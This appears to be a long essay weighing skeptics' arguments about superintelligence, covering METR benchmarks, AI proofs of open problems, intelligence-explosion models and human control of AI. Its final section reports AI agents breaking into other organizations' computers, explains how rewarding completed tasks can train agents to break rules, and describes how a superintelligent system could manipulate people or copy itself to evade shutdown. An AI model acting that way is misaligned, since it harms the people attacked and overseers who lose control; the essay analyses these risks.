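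In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger humanity. Witkin objects to the small, unrepresentative group of people who set the human times, and to tasks that involve no other agents and in which mistakes seldom carry a penalty. These are good reasons not to treat a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of someone's job. METR gives the same warning and compares its human times to those of a new hire who does not know the project. But errors of the size that ErnestScribbler found could not produce a thousandfold increase.

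Work inside AI companies shows how much AI's success depends on tidy tasks. Using company data, Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, even though Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Real assignments are often vague, depend on other people's work and have no automatic test of success.

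Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecasts such as AI 2027 implied. But progress is still fast. OpenAI's success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

METR answered some of the criticism on November 20 with a new set of evaluations, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

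### World models

LeCun's other main objection is that language models, which learn from text, lack a basic understanding of physical reality. According to The Decoder's report of his debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, he made this objection while accepting that the models are useful and have superhuman knowledge in written form. In his view, they would need a world model, the internal representation that his own design builds, to predict events and the results of their own actions. A child with a world model can tell, without having read about it, that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

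LeCun argues that predicting tokens won't produce machines that exceed human ability. The method works for text because a language model has a limited vocabulary and can give a probability to every possible next token. A video can continue in vastly more ways, and most of the differences, such as how each leaf on a tree moves, are unpredictable and unimportant. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system that predicts an abstract summary of the next scene and ignores such details. It would plan by imagining the results of different actions and choosing those it expects to best meet its objectives.

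He also favors energy-based models, which score a whole answer at once instead of committing to it token by token. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that turning these scores into probabilities would require summing a quantity over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Developers therefore have to avoid or approximate the sum, whereas an autoregressive model only has to compare the possible next tokens at each step.

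Brown replied that a simple objective can produce complicated abilities. Evolution selects for leaving offspring, and it produced brains. He also pointed to models solving Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and to studies that found internal pathways for arithmetic and other mathematics that nobody had programmed. The comparison with evolution shows that a simple training goal can produce a complex system, but not that predicting text is enough.

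One can test part of LeCun's claim by giving AI unfamiliar surroundings to explore. ARC-AGI-3 does this with interactive puzzles whose rules a player has to discover, so it is close to Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. He considered this effectively human parity on the test.

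MindStudio notes that OpenAI let Astra keep its reasoning from one step to the next, while older models in the comparison worked under less favorable conditions. This makes the improvement over earlier scores less certain, but Astra's own result still stands. The ARC Prize team has said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Astra's result refutes the claim that such models cannot work out the rules of a new environment. However, the puzzles are small digital worlds with clear goals, so the result does not settle LeCun's claim about the physical world.

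Robots provide more direct evidence on that claim. On RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, beating most AI systems built specifically to control robots. The version released about two months earlier scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2 has also used physical robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, according to Anthropic's launch text, which thezvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic says that the model's skills extend to tasks it was not explicitly trained to do.

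A model that began by learning from text can acquire some physical skill, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it has no useful representation of the world. But it scores far below perfect even in simulation, and handling a bottle cap is much easier than a plumber's work. LeCun may still be right that a system built around physical prediction would learn such skills better.

### Answers nobody had

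An open problem is the clearest test of whether AI can reason beyond its training data, because nobody has written down the answer. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, had been open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov had used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge, by his own account, replaced it with a series of mathematical transformations. Claude determined how many the argument needed.

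Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The proof was a joint achievement and built on earlier ideas, as nearly all mathematics does, but the model did something that no mathematician since Riemann had managed to do.

In September, OpenAI's agents had already resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, according to Hindustan Times. In late November, Anthropic proved that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the still-open P versus NP question. Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them largely by itself. Language models can do more than repeat or rearrange what they have read, contrary to what some people said.

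Examinations are weaker evidence because someone already knows the answers, but they cover more subjects. Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which describes the test, reports a best score of 8% on the full set. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 65%, both with tools, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November. No human expert is likely to know so much about so many fields.

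AI is less impressive at deciding what is worth investigating. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions examined 936 AI agents that each produced a scientific study over 12 weeks. People set broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher on rigor and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or kind of problem, compared with 89% of the human papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*.

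The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, as Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

The agents in both experiments had to choose a promising direction, whereas the mathematicians' models started from a question people had already identified as important. Reinforcement learning works best when success is quick and easy to check. A proof is right or wrong, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Developers have therefore found it harder to train models to choose directions than to write proofs.

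### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 Etzioni listed some achievements that would warn people if human-level AI were approaching. He called them canaries, after the birds that coal miners used to detect poisonous gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarizes the list from his article in MIT Technology Review. Their status in December 2026 is as follows:

- AI passes limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas. These are sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", in which a reader needs common sense to know what "it" means. This has happened, and language models now handle such sentences easily.
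- AI formulates its own learning problems, without people deciding what a system should learn and from what data. This has partly happened. The 936 agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments, but only within themes that people had set, and AI-designed evaluations did not satisfy METR's staff.
- Cars drive themselves fully. This has happened in some cities under ordinary conditions, but not everywhere that people drive.
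- AI does a doctor's job. This has not clearly happened. Journal du Net counts health among the subjects in which the best models rival leading human experts on tests, but a doctor also has to examine patients and take responsibility for their care.

Etzioni thought that by the time AI passed the full Turing test, it would be too late for a warning.

Driverless cars can have fewer accidents than most human drivers without fully exceeding human ability. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, and the company found that over more than 270 million driverless miles they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), California barred them from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars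 that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but most human drivers would know not to drive around a police roadblock.

The canaries, warning signs such as driverless cars and AI doctors, have been a poor guide to the order in which abilities would arrive. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before it could drive reliably through roadworks. Anyone who waited for those signs before taking advanced AI seriously would have missed its achievements in mathematics and its growing skill at cyberattacks. The remaining signs are more useful as evidence about superintelligence, which would also have to be good at driving and medicine.

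### Why this is not yet superintelligence

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligent system to far surpass the best people in practically every field. The results in mathematics meet that standard in parts of one field at most. Epoch AI has tested the best models on more ordinary work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch writer argued that benchmarks tend to share the same limitations and proposed having people grade AI on tasks they had done at work.

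Epoch published a larger test of this kind, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, on November 17, 2026. None of the six recent models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two had roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

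The models also rated their own output above better work by people. LeCun's concern about errors applies again here, in a more limited form. A proof checker identifies exactly which step is wrong, but if a model rates its own weak report as excellent, that rating won't lead it to revise the report.

Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real projects, such as architectural drawings or animations, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Despite this rapid increase, Fable 5's work was still worse than the professional's on more than four projects in five.

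Even a much lower standard than exceeding human ability is hard to meet. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches most experts at the majority of intellectual work people do on computers. This definition is generous because it leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he concludes that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies but still falls well behind people at important parts of many tasks.

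Present evidence supports LeCun's claim that language models are not yet humanlike, but not his claim that they cannot become so. An AI system could also surpass people without resembling a human mind, as chess programs do at chess. Whether current methods can produce superintelligence depends on whether developers can train judgment, originality and physical skill as effectively as they have trained mathematics and coding. Nobody has shown that they can, though no known principle rules it out.

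Past weaknesses have often been temporary. Researchers retested 20 models for 50 behaviors that scientific papers had described between late 2022 and late 2025, such as inventing academic references. Nearly half had mostly disappeared in newer models, on average about 16 months after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. METR found that models from Anthropic, a leading AI company, were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

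A skeptic who points to something AI cannot do today should therefore explain why the next few generations won't be able to do it either. Skeptics have one good candidate for a lasting weakness. In the retest, newer models favored their own writing over that of other models and people more strongly than older models had, one of three behaviors that had become more pronounced.

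## Whether AI research done by AI would lead to runaway improvement

AI's remaining weaknesses would matter less if AI could do the research that removes them. Whether such research would lead to runaway improvement depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Better AI provides more or better researchers, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Philosophers argued about this for decades without any data, until some became available in 2026.

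### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, published the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

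The word "unquestionably" hides an assumption about how large each improvement will be. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, brings it into the open by dividing the argument into three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that happens, superintelligence will follow soon after. Chalmers means AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

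Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop could each prevent this. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

For the first premise, Chalmers supplements his argument from evolution with the argument that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate. The second premise requires a method of creating intelligence that people can extend. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses, and a more exact simulation of a brain is no smarter than the brain. Chalmers expects that machine learning, by contrast, could be improved soon after it reached human level.

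The intelligence explosion occurs in the third premise, where Chalmers imagines a series of AI systems, each of which designs the next. The series reaches superintelligence if gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis. If the thesis is false, the series can level off before reaching superintelligence. For example, if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the gains never stop but total only about 21%.

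Chalmers defends the thesis briefly. He suggests that Turing was not vastly more capable than an average person, yet Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. He also considers the thesis the most promising place to attack the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 people who commented on his paper for a special journal issue focused on the thesis.

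Chalmers's argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system build others with more of that ability. It does not need intelligence to be a single quantity. If the ability is programming, other abilities would increase only as far as they correlate with it. That is a serious restriction for today's AI, which codes far better than it chooses research questions.

### Thorstad's objections

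Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity. Even a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence.

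Forecasters have misjudged rapid growth before. A well-known 1960 model projected that world population would reach infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has slowed.

Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find, which would still be true if AI replaced human researchers. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they won less than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the computing industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold.

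He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Some of the slow parts of AI development are physical, such as mining materials and building power stations and chip factories. Physics also limits chips, since the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom and chips overheat if they draw too much power.

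Finally, Thorstad argues that more computing power brings weak returns in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in performance.

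Chalmers's Turing example does not answer these points. It comes from the beginning of computing, when many of the easier discoveries were still to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad is right that one favorable case cannot support a claim about every later generation of AI.

Defenders have better replies to the other objections. Chalmers grants that physics sets limits, but sees little reason to think that human brains are close to them. He also points out that how fast intelligence grows depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, for example, gaining 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting fits Thorstad's argument better than chess does.

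AI could also speed up research without becoming any smarter. If a company makes its software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or run each one twice as fast. Chalmers notes that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

### A model of the returns to research

Economists have a simple formula for the race between growing research effort and harder problems. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a given amount of computing can achieve with it, and let *R* be research effort. Then:

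growth rate of A = k × Rᵃ × A⁻ᵇ

The constant *k* sets the pace. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Bostrom's informal version has the same structure, with the rate of improvement equal to design effort divided by difficulty.

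While people do the research, *R* depends mainly on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ, and progress accelerates if *a* is greater than *b*, that is, if r = a/b exceeds 1. For each doubling of research effort, *r* is the number of times software quality can double before progress starts to slow.

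| | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = 0.6, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months | 3.7 years | 10 years |

At a steady pace, ten doublings would take five years. The first case is an explosion in the mathematical sense, because the doubling times shrink toward zero and their sum is finite. But it accelerates slowly at first. The pace has only doubled by the time software is a thousand times better, so a value of *r* slightly above 1 would not take AI from human-level to superintelligent in a few days.

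A value below 1 also does not guarantee a slow transition. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten and *a* were 0.6, progress would immediately become four times as fast. In the second case, it would then slow down, but it would not return to its old pace until software had improved a thousandfold. People worried about losing control of AI could have good reason to fear such a burst even though it would eventually end.

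The formula also shows that Thorstad's evidence on research productivity is less damaging than it looks. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so the industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, to keep up that pace. Dividing 21 by a little over four gives an *r* of about 5 for Moore's law. Although ideas got much harder to find, progress would have accelerated if research effort had grown in proportion to chip capacity.

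Computers have helped to design computers for decades, but research effort did not grow that way. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding quotes Naam's example of Intel, which used its faster chips to run better design software and then design even faster chips. Intel kept improving its chips without runaway improvement. Naam and Vinding take this as evidence that machines improving machines is a familiar process, slowed by familiar constraints. The example is good evidence about partial automation, but weak evidence about a laboratory whose researchers are software, because Intel did not gain engineers whenever its chips improved.

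### When computing power runs short

Vinding's other argument is harder to answer. He writes that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, other bottlenecks such as hardware and energy would soon appear. AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which require chips.

The model can include this by splitting research effort into thinking, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*:

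R = Lˢ × C¹⁻ˢ

Here *s* is the share of the work that depends on thinking. If *C* is fixed and only *L* grows with software quality, progress accelerates only when s × r exceeds 1. If *r* is 1.2 and thinking accounts for half the work, the product is 0.6, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, as in the pessimistic case. With the same *r*, thinking would have to account for more than 83% of the work for progress to accelerate.

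This version still assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If it can't, research effort reaches a ceiling. With *b* at 0.5, each doubling of software quality would then take about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

Defenders reply that the supply of experiments is not fixed, because more efficient software reduces the computing power each one needs. They add that better researchers need fewer experiments. This reply holds if small experiments reliably predict results in large models. If researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the best models, which keeps growing, the computing power needed per experiment may not fall at all.

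### Estimates of r

Researchers have tried to measure *r* by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then all at Epoch AI, estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. This is below 1, but a modest error could mean the true value is above 1, and a chess program is a narrow example.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, reviewed evidence of this kind in 2025. They used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Their simulations start once AI has fully automated AI research and allow for returns that shrink as software nears its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D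 Acceleration* also mentions economic models in which many years of progress take only months.

Estimates of the compute bottleneck are even less settled. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, computing power and researchers could replace one another, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. They then analyzed the same companies and years but accounted for frontier experiments growing along with AI models. In that version, computing power and researchers were each of little use without the other, so a shortage of chips could stop an explosion.

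All these estimates have the same difficulty. AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell from their history which produced the progress. Dietterich asked in Phoenix what experiments could test the idea. One would vary either the number of researchers or the number of chips and hold the other fixed, but no leading company has publicly run such an experiment at full scale.

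Thorstad said the hypothesis deserves low credence until its defenders produce strong evidence. A range from 0.4 to 3.6 is not strong evidence for an explosion, but it also doesn't justify confidence that one won't happen.

### The pace of Anthropic's models

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

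Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes findings based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to those findings, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3.

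The estimated speedup depends a good deal on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different treatments of the benchmarks give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic had the same problem in the spring, when it got a speedup of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

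Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives some of METR's reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the figure could be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Reasoning models are an obvious candidate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to these models. A new technique like this can speed up progress for a while even if people do all the research.

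Outsiders cannot check the 80%, the most important number in the debate, and must rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a sensible reason for secrecy if the acceleration is dangerous.

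If METR is right, AI now contributes enough to research to outpace the growing difficulty of the problems, at least at one company for one year. Skeptics who thought AI assistance would make little difference to AI research were wrong. Some people worried about AI risk were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi.

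But the pace can double at any value of *r*. With *a* at 0.6, roughly tripling research effort doubles the pace, and good tools could triple effort once and then raise it no further. Estimating *r* requires knowing how much research effort rose and whether the pace keeps rising as software improves. People also still run the research. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them, although METR found signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. The model's condition that research effort grows in proportion to software quality therefore does not yet hold.

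METR's remarks on bottlenecks bear more directly on *r*. It found no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of algorithmic ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against *r* being far below 1. But METR was not confident in its assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

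### What employees report

Anthropic's employees report a much bigger change than the benchmarks show. According to The Indian Express, employees using the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier. If research effort had risen twelvefold, progress would be more than four times as fast with an *a* of 0.6, but METR found it was about twice as fast.

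The simplest explanation is that the employees overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how strong even a fourfold claim is. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

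Bottlenecks could also explain part of the gap. If AI writes code 12 times as fast but a researcher still waits a week for an experiment to finish, the researcher can be right about the coding speedup even if the company moves only twice as fast.

Counting code has the same weakness. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One of the company's internal tests, in which each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster, comes closer to measuring research. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is direct evidence that AI can improve the software used to train AI. But speed is easy to measure, and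 code that has already been sped up this much may have little left to improve.

METR used to measure the effect of AI tools with controlled experiments, in which it gave developers tasks and allowed AI on only some of them. METR (2026) reported in February that these experiments had become difficult because some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of them. It concluded that its estimate was probably a bad guide to the tools' real effect.

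### Better algorithms and more chips

An intelligence explosion on existing chips is possible only if better software can achieve a great deal by itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports the view that it can in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), where he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

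Kaplan also published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The gap was larger between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. Most of the gain must have come from what the companies did after pretraining.

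Some of that gain required extra computing power for reinforcement learning, so models with equal pretraining loss can differ in the total computing power used to train them. Kaplan's account also gives no value for *r*, because it describes how much software improved but not how much research effort that took. Companies could have achieved the same progress with an *r* of 0.75 by increasing their staff and experiments fast enough.

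The rest of Kaplan's account favors the other side, because he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he means that researchers are short of chips for experiments, then the bottleneck in the model is real, and AI systems doing research would reach it as soon as they outnumbered the experiments they could run. So even if software produced most past progress, it might be unable to sustain an explosion by itself.

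### Forecasts of AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AI research between November 20 and December 20, 2025, with the possibility of runaway improvement in mind. It used performance on difficult programming problems as an early sign of AI's ability to improve AI. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hardest problems on one benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

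Progress on this question came five years sooner than the experts predicted, though the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them. Their mistake is a reason to give less weight to forecasts that AI research will stay mostly human for decades. It has little bearing on *r*, because the panel was predicting how good models would be at programming, not how much each improvement would help produce the next.

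The panel's forecast for data centers is more relevant to the bottleneck. The median expert expected the largest ones to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Chips will also do more with each gigawatt, so the computing power available to AI researchers would not be fixed. But power capacity that grows two and a half times in six years would not keep up with software that doubles every few months.

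The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, moved its forecast five months earlier and cited METR's findings as its biggest new piece of evidence. It now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). A doubled pace does justify an earlier date, since the remaining work will take less time even if the pace never rises again. But to judge whether such a system would then set off an explosion, the forecasters have the same uncertain estimates of *r* as everyone else.

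## Whether capable systems would stay under human direction

Fast progress in AI would be much less dangerous if people could reliably direct AI systems and stop them when something went wrong. Many skeptics think people can, because they regard AI as a tool. People who worry about existential risk expect a very capable system to behave more like an agent, which finds its own way to reach a goal. Respondents to Field's survey were divided in the same way. For years the two sides argued mostly from thought experiments and laboratory tests. Then, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers.

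### Tools and agents

Etzioni argued in 2014 that people who fear AI confuse intelligence, the ability to solve problems, with autonomy, the ability to decide which problems to work on. A chess program plays brilliantly, but it did not choose to play and cannot take up something else when the game ends. On this view, a more intelligent machine is a better tool, and it has only as much autonomy as people give it. NDTV Profit reports that Ng takes a similar position, arguing that a single company largely controls the agents.

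Etzioni's distinction is sound, but companies now add autonomy because customers want it. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent may work on an assignment for a day or more, deciding by itself which files to open and what to try when something fails.

People who worry about existential risk argue that a capable system could stop following human direction without choosing its own final goal. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completed tasks. Suppose that an agent practices on 1,000 tasks, that it can complete 50 of them only by breaking a rule, and that the grader checks only the result. An agent that always obeys can earn at most 950 rewards, while one that breaks rules when it gets stuck can earn 1,000. Training therefore favors the second agent, which learns to treat restrictions as obstacles to work around, like bugs in a program. Developers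 can correct this by penalizing violations, but only if their graders notice them.

### Chances to intervene

Someone can accept that AI systems act as agents and still expect people to stop a dangerous one in time. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. They reconstruct it from what skeptics have said in books, articles and interviews. Before a superintelligent system could destroy humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints:

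- building the system at all
- giving up control of the resources it runs on
- automating the entire economy
- letting it have weapons of mass destruction
- failing to switch it off once it became a threat

People could intervene at any of these checkpoints. Pinker relies on the first, and his advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligent system would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and would therefore have reason to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, though mainly because people could misuse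 it.

Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after superintelligence arrives offer little protection. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes planning and social skills, so such a system could manipulate people, make money on financial markets, or break into computers. It could foresee an attempt to shut it down and copy itself elsewhere first. It might also be so deeply embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. Companies could create this situation themselves by coming to depend on a system that works well.

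This reply is strong partly because a superintelligent system would, almost by definition, be better than people at avoiding shutdown. It is less persuasive about systems that are dangerous but still clumsy, which people might well be able to switch off. Richards's point about dependence also applies only while a system needs people, because after that it would lose this reason to cooperate.

Swoboda and colleagues think a more promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build a system. This checkpoint works only if people recognize that a system will be dangerous and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. The researchers doubt that either condition would be met. New models have had abilities that their developers did not predict, and competition encourages companies to play down risks. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined the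 pause.

There is now some evidence, however, that a company will sometimes stop after a bad scare, even when stopping is expensive. After the incident of July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. But OpenAI stopped because it had seen its agents do something alarming, and a pause by one company does not show that its competitors would stop too.

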